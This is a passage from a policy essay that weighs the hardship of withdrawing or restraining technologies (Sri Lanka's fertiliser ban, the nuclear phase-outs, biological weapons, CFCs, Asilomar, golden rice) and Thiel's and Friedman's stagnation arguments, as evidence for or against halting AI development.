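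The average is quite sensitive to how the model represents the ban. An earlier version, *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (2023), treated it as an increase in the cost of importing fertiliser. That only halved fertiliser use in the model, and the average loss was 1.5 percent. The new version limits the quantity of imports directly, which is closer to what happened.

Separating the ban's effects from those of the wider crisis is harder, because the crisis helped cause the ban. The government had cut taxes sharply at the end of 2019, and the pandemic then stopped tourism, a main source of foreign currency. Foreign reserves were down to an estimated $3.1 billion by December 2021, according to S&P Global, and even before the ban the government was struggling to pay for the free fertiliser it gave rice farmers. Without a ban, Sri Lanka would probably still have imported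 less fertiliser than usual. The 7.3 percent figure compares the ban with normal supply, so it may overstate the ban's own effect.

Comparing exporters partly addresses this problem. All of them faced the same falling currency and fuel shortages, but exports by firms selling the crops that need the most fertiliser fell 35 percent relative to the others. This is good evidence that the loss of fertiliser, and not only the general crisis, damaged farming.

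Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban is much weaker evidence that withdrawing a technology causes unrest. Farmers were among the first groups to protest, as Mongabay notes, and many lost faith in the government. But the crowds that filled Colombo from March 2022 were angry about long power cuts and shortages of fuel and cooking gas, which the ban had not caused. In April the government stopped paying its foreign debts. The rupee lost nearly 45 percent of its value against the dollar that year, which made all imports more expensive, including food. In July protesters occupied the president's residence and Rajapaksa fled the country. A debt crisis that severe would very likely have caused protests anyway, and the ban added farmers, a large group with a separate grievance.

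Sri Lanka went through hardship and some deadly violence, but the state did not collapse. Parliament chose a new president, and the International Monetary Fund approved a $3 billion loan in 2023. Sri Lanka could also buy rice from countries where farmers still had fertiliser. Its rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 in 2021, according to Global Press Journal. If every country gave up synthetic nitrogen at once, none would have rice to sell to the others.

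### Germany closes its reactors

Before 2011 Germany had 17 nuclear reactors, which produced about a quarter of its electricity. Governments had argued for a decade over how soon to close them. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, and large protests at home, Angela Merkel's government took eight of the older reactors offline and then decided to close them permanently. The others closed in stages, the last three in April 2023.

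*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. As *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power station's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable energy supply and transmission limits. They then ran the model with and without the closures and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out.

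Coal and imported electricity filled most of the gap. The three economists put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or 0.1 to 0.3 percent of Germany's annual economic output at the time. Most of that cost came from early deaths due to air pollution.

A summary by the Toulouse School of Economics gives the death toll in an earlier draft as 1,100 a year, with each life valued at $7.9 million. That draft estimated the total cost at $12 billion, well above the published range. At the same value per life, the published costs would correspond to roughly 200 to 1,100 deaths a year. If the true number were 500, Germany's extra coal smoke would kill 4,000 people in eight years, as many as United Nations agencies expected Chernobyl to kill among those most exposed to its radiation.

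This harm was not visible in the statistics on coal output or electricity prices. The draft paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) shows that output from German coal plants stayed about level between 2010 and 2017, while wholesale electricity became cheaper. Over the same years, Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity. If the reactors had kept running, much of that new wind and solar power would have replaced coal, but instead it made up for part of the lost nuclear output.

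The phase-out also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think these benefits justified the phase-out. Many Germans evidently disagreed, since 81 percent supported it in a 2015 survey. One reason may be that a meltdown is easier to picture than deaths from air pollution, which are hard to trace to any particular power station.

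### Cold winters in Japan

Japan's withdrawal was faster and more complete. Reactors had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity, and within 14 months of the Fukushima accident every one had stopped. Power companies brought old, often idle generators back into service and imported more coal, oil and gas to run them. The area around Tokyo had rolling blackouts in the weeks after the earthquake, but Japan did not suffer the lasting loss of power that the 1970s argument implied for a country that lost so much of its supply.

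The harm came through electricity bills. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, took advantage of the fact that Japan had ten regional electricity monopolies, some of which had relied on reactors for 44 percent of their power and one of which had none. Prices rose by as much as 38 percent in the Tokyo region but by about 15 percent where reactors had mattered little. The three economists compared 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014, month by month, and worked in three steps:

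- When electricity prices rose 10 percent, households used about 3 percent less, with a stronger response in winter than in summer.
- Deaths increased in cold weather, mostly from heart disease and strokes.
- Cold killed more people when electricity was expensive. A 10 percent price rise increased the effect of each hour below freezing by about a third.

They calculated from these results that higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. They extrapolated this to more than 4,500 deaths nationwide, since the cities held 28 percent of the population.

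Energy-saving campaigns could have distorted the result, since they began at the same time as the shutdown, so Neidell and colleagues adjusted for whatever changed in each city in each year. Most Japanese homes heat with electric air conditioners, and the result held when the researchers left out the northern regions, where kerosene and gas heaters are more common. The national figure is less certain, because it assumes that people in small towns respond to prices and cold in the same way as people in big cities. World oil prices were also high in 2012 and account for some of the increase in bills.

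They compare these deaths with the toll of the accident, citing a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. The higher prices killed more people than the accident only if the national extrapolation is about right, because 1,280 is slightly below the accident's combined total of 1,362. Closing the remaining reactors could not undo the accident, so a government should instead weigh the deaths from higher prices against the chance of an accident at one of those reactors. In 2011, Japan had good reason to worry about another accident, because reactors on other coasts were exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis, but the risk probably didn't justify keeping all of them shut for years. The first one restarted in August 2015.

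Neidell and colleagues distinguish the high cost of building a reactor from the low cost of running an existing one. This matters for the hardship argument because their results support keeping working reactors open much more than they support building new ones.

### Speed, substitutes and money

Sri Lanka's loss was far larger than Germany's or Japan's. The extra fuel that Japan burned cost about 0.65 percent of its national income a year, roughly a tenth of the share that Sri Lankans lost on average.

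Substitutes explain most of the difference. Germany and Japan had other power stations already connected to the grid, and appliances work equally well on electricity from coal. In Winner's terms, this spare capacity protected them from apraxia. Farmers growing rice bred for urea had no comparable substitute.

The speed of the withdrawal made things worse. Thilak Kariyawasam, the president of the Lanka Organic Agriculture Movement, wanted farmers to use organic methods, but he pointed out that soil needs two or three seasons to build up the microbes that improve it. The government allowed no time for this. But a slower withdrawal would still have failed without a substitute. Bhutan spent nearly 20 years trying to make its farming fully organic and did not succeed.

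How much a government takes away also matters. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a third of the fertiliser that travels by sea. In Ghose and colleagues' model of Sri Lanka, a 36 percent loss of fertiliser supply lowered rice yields by 4.7 percent and average welfare by only 0.2 percent. The near-total ban had reduced average welfare by more than thirty times as much. Farmers who lose some of their fertiliser can use the rest where it does the most good, but those with almost none can't.

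The same research gives another reason to be wary of simple predictions of disaster. Field trials measure what happens when a few hundred farmers gain or lose fertiliser while wages and prices around them stay the same. In a national shortage, crop prices rise, farm wages fall, and farmers change how they grow their crops. In the model, these adjustments offset 39 percent of the fall in rice yields, so scaling up a small trial's result to the whole country would overestimate the damage to harvests. But the adjustment depends on higher food prices, and people who already spend most of their income on food cannot absorb much of an increase.

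In each country the harm depended on who could pay. Japanese households with money to spare kept the heating on. Neidell and colleagues suggest that poorer households suffered more, but they did not measure this. Governments can avoid some of this harm. A government that raises the price of electricity by closing reactors can help households with their winter bills, and one that bans fertiliser can compensate farmers, although Sri Lanka had little money left for that.

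### Restraining a technology early

People often argue that a technology is permanent because withdrawing it would do harm. The same harm is a reason to be careful with a technology that has not spread yet. If dependence grows with time, withdrawal does more harm the later it happens, so a society that might have to give up a technology would do better to find out early.

Let *B* be the benefits lost by declining to develop a technology, *W* the loss from withdrawing it after people depend on it, and *p* the probability that it will turn out to be so dangerous that people must withdraw it. Leaving aside the benefits people enjoy in the meantime, this argument for early restraint works when *B* is less than *p* × *W*. If withdrawal would cause ten times as much loss as never starting, restraint makes sense once the chance of having to withdraw exceeds 10 percent.

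Synthetic fertiliser is a hard case for applying this rule widely. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that wheat-eating countries would run short of bread within decades unless chemists learned to capture nitrogen from the air. This was a fairly good hardship argument for developing a new technology. Yet an official who judged the technology by its first few years might well have banned it, because Germany used synthetic ammonia to make explosives during the First World War, after the British navy cut off its supply of nitrate from Chile. A ban in 1918 would have prevented the world's present dependence on synthetic fertiliser, but it would also have meant more hunger and many fewer people. Collingridge's dilemma therefore counts against early restraint as well as for it, since nobody knows *p* or *B* at the start.

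Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people could correct cheaply, and keeping other options open. This is a milder restraint than a ban. A country can use high-yield rice and still maintain its older varieties, and a power company can keep old generators in working order. Japan's idle power stations, which must have looked like a waste of money in 2010, lowered *W* without requiring anyone to give up the benefits of nuclear power beforehand.

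The case for restraining AI early depends partly on whether such fallbacks would work. Fewer jobs and services depend on advanced AI now than will in ten years if development continues, so a halt would probably be less disruptive today than later. Hospitals and companies could limit the damage from a later withdrawal of ordinary AI by keeping staff who can do the work without it. That would be little help against a superintelligence that had escaped human control, because people could no longer withdraw it.

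## Technologies restrained before they spread

If restraining a technology early does less harm than withdrawing it late, there should be technologies that people gave up early without suffering much. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, and AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, have each collected examples.

### Two collections of cases

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least using, a technology. His examples include weapons that governments considered but never built, such as radioactive "death dust" and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Others are civilian, such as OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet. Maas's working list has about 160 candidates,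 though he says many need more study. The reasons for restraint include fear of harm, cost, infighting and lack of interest.

AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology, but gave it up because of ethical concerns or risks to other people. A company that drops an unprofitable product does not qualify. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases, which it lists in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

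- Geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power could have saved the countries that blocked it $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

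Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses similar cases in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to argue that economic pressure does not make every valuable technology inevitable. She adds that technologies are often delayed even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, yet nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. The delay in developing penicillin supports her point that economic forces are weaker than people think, but it also supports the hardship argument, because it shows that a great many people can die for lack of a technology without anybody noticing.

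### Choosing cases after the fact

These lists show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because nobody has counted the attempts. AI Impacts brainstorms, asks around and then picks a promising example to study. Finding 160 restrained technologies would be impressive out of 200 attempts, but much less so out of 10,000.

Maas thinks people are more likely to underestimate how often technologies have been restrained than to overestimate it. People remember the dangerous weapons that governments built, while plans for unbuilt ones get little attention. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas may be right, but nobody can tell which bias is larger without a count of the failed attempts at restraint.

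Another selection effect matters more for the hardship argument. Governments are more willing to restrain technologies they can easily do without, and they tend to lift restraints that cause hardship, as Sri Lanka did when it ended its fertiliser ban after seven months. The restraints that last are therefore mostly bearable. None of them brought down a society, which is reassuring but is weak evidence about the effects of giving up something far more valuable.

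AI Impacts explains its main doubt about its cases in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* A whole society gains from cleaner air or an earlier vaccine, but no single company can collect most of that gain, so the people who made the decision may have been tempted by something closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies, by contrast, clearly expect to collect a large share of what their products are worth.

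Some examples look weaker on inspection. Maas says early electric cars declined because people preferred petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, which most historians would not call a ban.

### Japan's guns

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin wrote that the country then returned to swords for more than two centuries. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, required gunmakers to get official permission for their orders, and bought fewer guns themselves. Perrin thought the samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. He had nuclear weapons in mind, and offered the story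 as evidence that people can choose to give up a weapon.

Historians of Japan have objected that the Tokugawa had ended the civil wars, so armies needed fewer weapons of every kind. Guns did not disappear either. David Howell's 2009 article on firearms in Tokugawa society describes farmers who used them to drive wild boar and deer away from their crops. In some places villagers had more guns than the samurai.

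The shoguns did control gunmaking, because they faced no serious military rival at home or abroad. No hardship followed for two centuries, but in 1853 American warships arrived and the shogunate had no artillery to match theirs. Japan suffered because other countries had better weapons, which supports the argument about rivals. It gives no reason to think Japan would have suffered if every country had stopped improving its guns.

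### A treaty with no inspectors

Biological weapons are a clearer case of countries renouncing a weapon. Britain put forward a draft treaty banning them in July 1969, and President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme that November. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) describes the pressure he was then under over the use of tear gas and Agent Orange in Vietnam. He gave up little, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies and disease is hard to aim. The final treaty opened for signature in 1972, and more than a hundred countries eventually joined it.

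Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, described what happened next in testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. At the end of 1971, months before the treaty was ready to sign, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people.

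American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders about their biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified. He also described an American blunder in which a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret programme, even after Nixon had renounced biological weapons. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this had not influenced their decision, but the episode shows how hard it is for a country to prove its restraint without inspections.

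The Biological Weapons Convention has done better at preventing the use of biological weapons than their development. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) report that the treaty has 188 member states and that its first 50 years saw no documented biological attack by one state on another. But the US State Department has found Russia, China and North Korea in breach of the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The department also complains that nobody ever verified that China dismantled its earlier offensive programme, the Washington Times (2025) reports.

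No country suffered hardship from lacking biological weapons, and the Soviet Union gained no visible advantage by cheating on the ban. The same level of compliance would be less reassuring for AI. A hidden stock of anthrax does most of its harm only if someone uses it or lets it escape, but people who fear losing control of superintelligence think the danger could begin as soon as somebody builds it.

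### Replacing CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Giving them up therefore meant withdrawing a technology that had already spread, though this one was unusually easy to withdraw. David Manheim, a supporter of regulating AI, cited the CFC ban as a precedent in a 2023 debate about pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

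In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their production of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. Later amendments to the protocol ended nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and in poorer ones by 2010. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch.

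Refrigerators kept working, so the hardship was small, though some people paid more. American regulators took CFC asthma inhalers off the market at the end of 2008, when the replacements were still under patent. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that privately insured patients paid an average of about $14 for a common inhaler in 2004 and $25 just after the ban. Many of the new refrigerants also turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

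Substitutes did the most to keep the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs in place, but the Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A secret AI project could not be detected by sampling the air, although it would need a lot of electricity and many specialised chips.

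### Cloned and edited children

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many governments soon banned human cloning, and no cloned child has yet been confirmed. Germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit, became practical in the 2010s with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *Trust in Science* (2017) compares the scientists who called for a ban on certain uses of CRISPR with those who had called for a halt to some genetic experiments in 1974. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those allowed exceptions.

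Grace considers this a notable example because countries held back without a worldwide agreement, even though genetic enhancement might make them more competitive. So far, however, they have given up only a possible future benefit. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, a success rate that few prospective parents would accept. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Those who lose out from the restraint are mainly the few couples who cannot do this and people who might one day have benefited from safer methods.

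The ban has not held completely. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Few scientists have wanted to follow him, partly because colleagues condemned him strongly, but the restraint might weaken as the methods improve. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

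Editing an embryo takes little equipment and few people, so a determined scientist can evade the law. Society can tolerate some evasion because each attempt affects one family at first. AI Impacts points out that society may not be able to tolerate evasion of a ban on AI. If a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, even a ban that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

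### Seven months without gene splicing

The pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974 and 1975, which involved combining genes from different species, is the best example of scientists stopping their own work and then starting again. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to join DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in animals, to other genetic material. A colleague worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut, and Berg agreed to postpone the experiment.

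Berg's restraint alone made little difference. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how a discovery in his group made gene splicing much simpler, and other advances soon overtook his private moratorium. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had inserted genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking everyone to stop experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that put DNA from animal viruses into them.

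Scientists everywhere complied, although many disliked the request, and the pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present, and agreed to resume most of the work under strict rules. The next year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that matched precautions to the danger of each experiment, as the National Library of Medicine describes in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The most dangerous work required airlocks and showers on the way out, and some experiments required bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

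Researchers followed the rules partly out of professional duty and partly because the NIH funded most of the work and could withdraw its money. Most of the burden fell on them, through delayed experiments and extra precautions. Patients may have waited slightly longer for the first drugs, although American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982.

The feared diseases never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Scientists knew very little about the risk in 1974, so delaying only seven months to find out more was reasonable, even though an opponent of an AI pause could now call Asilomar a false alarm.

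Berg doubted that the method would work for later disputes, in which people had money at stake or deeply opposed moral views. Gene splicing had almost no industry in 1974, while AI has an enormous one, and leading AI developers depend much less on public grants than gene-splicing researchers did.

A pause might also fail to end on time. Matthew Barnett, who opposed pausing AI in the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, pointed to bans on some kinds of genetic engineering and on above-ground nuclear tests, which began as temporary measures and became permanent. An AI pause would be less likely to become permanent if, like the Asilomar pause, it covered specific experiments and the people who called for it wanted to resume the work.

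### Restraint that cost lives

Golden rice is a less comfortable case for people who favour restraint. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced that they had engineered rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Opponents of genetically modified crops campaigned against the rice, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting, but a court blocked it in 2024.

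The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years since 2002 because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. Their figure is probably too high. The first version of the rice contained little beta-carotene, and a version with much more did not appear until 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have also argued that breeders struggled to produce a variety that yielded as well as ordinary rice. Even so, if the campaign against the rice caused only a tenth of the estimated loss, it did great harm to poor families who had no part in the dispute.

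Medical research offers a similar example. Grace notes that in the 1970s American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. A vaccine might have prevented only some of those deaths. The ban ended in 2006, but regulators had still not approved a strep A vaccine by 2025.

AI Impacts thinks challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier. Researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The estimate that earlier trials would have saved 100,000 to a million lives seems optimistic, because factories could not make enough doses for everyone in the first months, but saving even a few thousand people would have justified a trial with young, healthy volunteers. AI Impacts suggests that regulators hold back because people blame them if they approve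 something that goes wrong, but hardly anyone blames them for a delay.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this criticism of regulators. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that the US drug regulator kills far more people by delaying good medicines than it saves by blocking bad ones. They would ban superintelligence but loosen the rules on medicine, housing and nuclear power.

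None of these delays caused riots or threatened a government. The losses were scattered, like the deaths from German coal smoke, and most of the people affected never knew what they had missed. A halt to AI could do serious harm in the same way, by delaying new treatments, without causing the violence that the hardship argument predicts.

### What AI has in common with these cases

Four features help explain why some restraints were easier than others. A technology is harder to restrain if it wins wars, makes money or is cheap to copy, and easier to restrain if outsiders can see who is working on it.

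| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Cheap to copy | Easy to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Low during the long peace | Modest | Fairly | Gunmakers, yes |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for nuclear powers | None | Fairly | No |
| CFCs | Little | High, but replaceable | Fairly | Yes, in air samples |
| Human cloning and germline editing | Little | Low so far | Yes | Not reliably |
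| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Possible | Years away | Yes | Through public grants |
| Golden rice | None | Low | Yes, from saved seed | Yes, in fields |
| Frontier AI | High | Very high | Finished models, yes; training, no | Data centres, yes; what they run, less so |

Frontier AI has more military and commercial value than anything else in the table. Maas adds that restraint came more easily when a technology needed many years of work before it could earn anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public already disliked it. He thinks these conditions are missing or weaker for AI. The feature of AI that most favours restraint is its visibility, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips. But AI Impacts notes that outsiders may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.

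Opponents of a halt can also reply that nobody has yet given up a technology with as many uses as AI. CFCs had a handful of uses, golden rice has one, and a biological weapon is useful only to people who want to cause disease. AI already helps with programming, medicine, teaching and scientific research, and developers expect it to do much more. Each additional use gives more people a reason to oppose a ban and makes it less likely that a single substitute could replace AI in all its uses.

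Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a ban need not end those uses. People could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and governments could allow specialised medical AI under supervision. The better inspectors could check that nobody was using the same chips to develop more capable systems, the more of these uses could continue. If the checks worked, the halt would mostly prevent development rather than remove existing systems, and it would do far less immediate harm than losing all the current uses.

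Their answer does less to address the benefits that better systems might bring later. Geoengineering is the closest precedent in size, since it too could be worth trillions of dollars a year. Opponents have blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, which nobody can do without experiments. But most of the warming it might prevent is still to come, so the restraint has not yet been tested in the period when geoengineering could bring the most benefit.

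Grace argues that a technology that would destroy its makers has no value for them to give up, so refusing to build unaligned superintelligence is no sacrifice if it is very likely to kill everyone. Her argument works only for people who already agree about the danger. A ban would also have to hold in any country whose government puts the risk at 1 percent, and that government would see the ban as a huge sacrifice.

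## Does a society without growth turn violent?

The countries that held back golden rice or vaccine trials each lost one technology, and the rest of their economies carried on. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, thinks stopping AI would be different because he sees little else still advancing. He believes societies without growth turn violent or authoritarian. If he is right, the main danger of a halt is violence or authoritarian rule, more than missing out on products or medicines.

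### Thiel's argument

Thiel has made this case in interviews and essays over more than a decade. Put together, it runs:

1. People want what others have, which makes them rivals.
2. Growth keeps the peace, because everyone can gain at once.
3. Under stagnation, a long period with little or no growth in technology and output per person, politics becomes a fight over shares and ends in violence or authoritarian rule.
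4. AI is almost the only technology still advancing quickly.
5. Stopping AI is therefore more dangerous than going on with it.

The idea about rivalry comes from René Girard, a French scholar who taught Thiel at Stanford. Girard thought that people learn what to want by copying one another, so they want the same things and fight over them. In his account, early societies ended such fights by uniting against a scapegoat. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024), Thiel says that Girard read the Bible's prophecies about the end of the world as predictions of what people would do with ever more powerful technology. People disagree about how much Thiel's politics owe to Girard, and Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* finds the supposed causal link unconvincing.

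In a 2019 interview with Eric Weinstein, transcribed in *Political Violence and Distraction Theories*, Thiel said that growth helps a democracy because it lets legislators strike bargains that give every group something. Suppose one group receives half of a country's income. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year, the group's share can fall to about 37 percent over ten years without its income falling. With growth of 0.5 percent, its share can fall only to about 48 percent. With no growth, one group's income can rise only if another's falls.

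Thiel doubts that Western democracy could survive without growth. He told Weinstein that growth stopped in the 1930s and political systems became fascist or communist. If it stopped again, he expected more violence by states against their own citizens, more wars over resources, or some "deformed" way of keeping people passive, such as everyone smoking marijuana all day. UnHerd's *Peter Thiel on the dangers of progress* (2022) quotes him as saying that when growth stops, institutions "lie and they become sociopathic". His example was universities, where academics fight over a shrinking number of paid posts.

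The 1930s are weaker evidence than he suggests. Britain, the United States, Canada and Sweden stayed democratic throughout the Depression, while Lenin and Mussolini had taken power before it began.

Thiel applies the argument to AI because he thinks progress slowed almost everywhere else after about 1970. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that AI was "the only thing we have", according to extracts in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025). He would also like cures for dementia and trips to Mars, but he would accept AI despite its dangers if there was nothing else. He also objects to a halt partly because of who would enforce it. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe treat AI moratoriums as steps towards a world power.

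### Two difficulties

Girard's theory fits badly with the claim that growth keeps the peace. If people want something because their neighbour has it, making more of everything won't satisfy them. The economist Fred Hirsch pointed out in 1976 that some goods, such as a top job or a house in the best street, are valuable because few people can have them. A richer country can build more houses and pay more professors, but it can't put everyone at the best university.

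The other difficulty is that Thiel doubts AI is powerful enough to do what his argument requires. He told Douthat that AI was roughly as important as the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps one percentage point a year to growth for 10 or 15 years. He wasn't sure that this would end the stagnation. An extra point a year for 15 years would make people about 16 percent richer, which is well worth having. But a country that went without it would keep growing at its earlier rate, so on Thiel's own estimate a halt would prolong the conditions of the past fifty years, not bring growth to zero. When UnHerd asked him how to restart progress, he suggested reforming zoning laws and the US drug regulator, neither of which requires better AI.

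A defender can reply that Thiel underestimates AI, since many people who build it expect far more growth from it than he does. But a technology strong enough to end stagnation on its own is also more likely to be able to escape human control. A higher estimate of AI's power therefore strengthens the Need premise but makes the Comparison premise harder to defend.

Thiel also concedes that stagnation has had benefits. In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a transcript of a conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he says the whole world might have blown up by now if weapons and reactors had kept advancing at their old speed. He still thinks the slowdown "deeply deranged our society", but it is odd to call a slowdown the more dangerous choice when it may have prevented a nuclear war.

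### Friedman's version

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman makes a more careful case in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argues that when most people's living standards are rising, a society usually becomes more tolerant, generous to the poor, open to talent and democratic. When living standards stagnate or fall, it usually stops improving in these ways and often goes backwards.

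Friedman's explanation offers an answer to the problem with Girard. In a lecture about the book, *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), he says that people judge how well they live by two comparisons, with their own past and with the people around them. Only the first comparison can come out well for everyone. Friedman supposes that people who are getting ahead of their own past care less about getting ahead of others, and so resist less when immigrants or minorities do well. There is plenty of evidence that people make both comparisons, but he says it is "simply an assumption" that one kind of satisfaction can replace the other.

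Friedman's main example in the lecture is American attitudes to immigration. After the Civil War, anti-immigrant violence largely disappeared as industry grew. Hostility returned during the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s, faded when growth recovered, and came back after two downturns following the First World War. Congress then passed harsh immigration quotas, and the Ku Klux Klan reached the height of its influence. Congress replaced the quota system in 1965, in the middle of a long boom. *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007) adds cases from Europe, including Germany, where the Nazis won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, after three years of depression.

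Friedman says he is describing a tendency, not a law of physics, and he also lists exceptions. American democracy grew stronger during the Depression, perhaps because so many people were in trouble together that they stopped competing. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s, and France adopted major labour reforms in 1936, both in hard times.

That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test. A critical review, also titled *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, says Friedman is so unclear about what growth is supposed to improve that readers end up arguing over whether his examples support him. The boom of the 1960s, for example, brought immigration reform and civil rights laws, but also the deadliest American riots in decades, including one in Detroit in 1967 that killed 43 people. Friedman can count those years as a success because he is concerned with tolerance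 and rights, but they are a problem for Thiel, who is concerned with violence.

Friedman also predicted that China would become significantly more liberal and democratic within his audience's lifetimes if it kept growing as fast as it had been. Output per person has more than doubled since then, and the government has become more repressive. Thiel suggested to the Hoover Institution in 2022 that China had to clamp down because its growth had slowed. The timing only partly fits, since Xi Jinping began tightening control around 2013, when the economy was still growing by more than 7 percent a year. Poland's economy was also growing fast, at one of the highest rates in Europe, when its voters elected a government in 2015 that went on to weaken the independence of the courts.

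If Friedman is right, a halt to AI would do harm beyond the loss of income. Families and companies ignore growth's effect on tolerance and democracy when they decide how much to save and invest, just as drivers ignore the pollution from their cars. But he mostly predicts a meaner society, with harsher immigration laws and less help for the poor, which is far from collapse.

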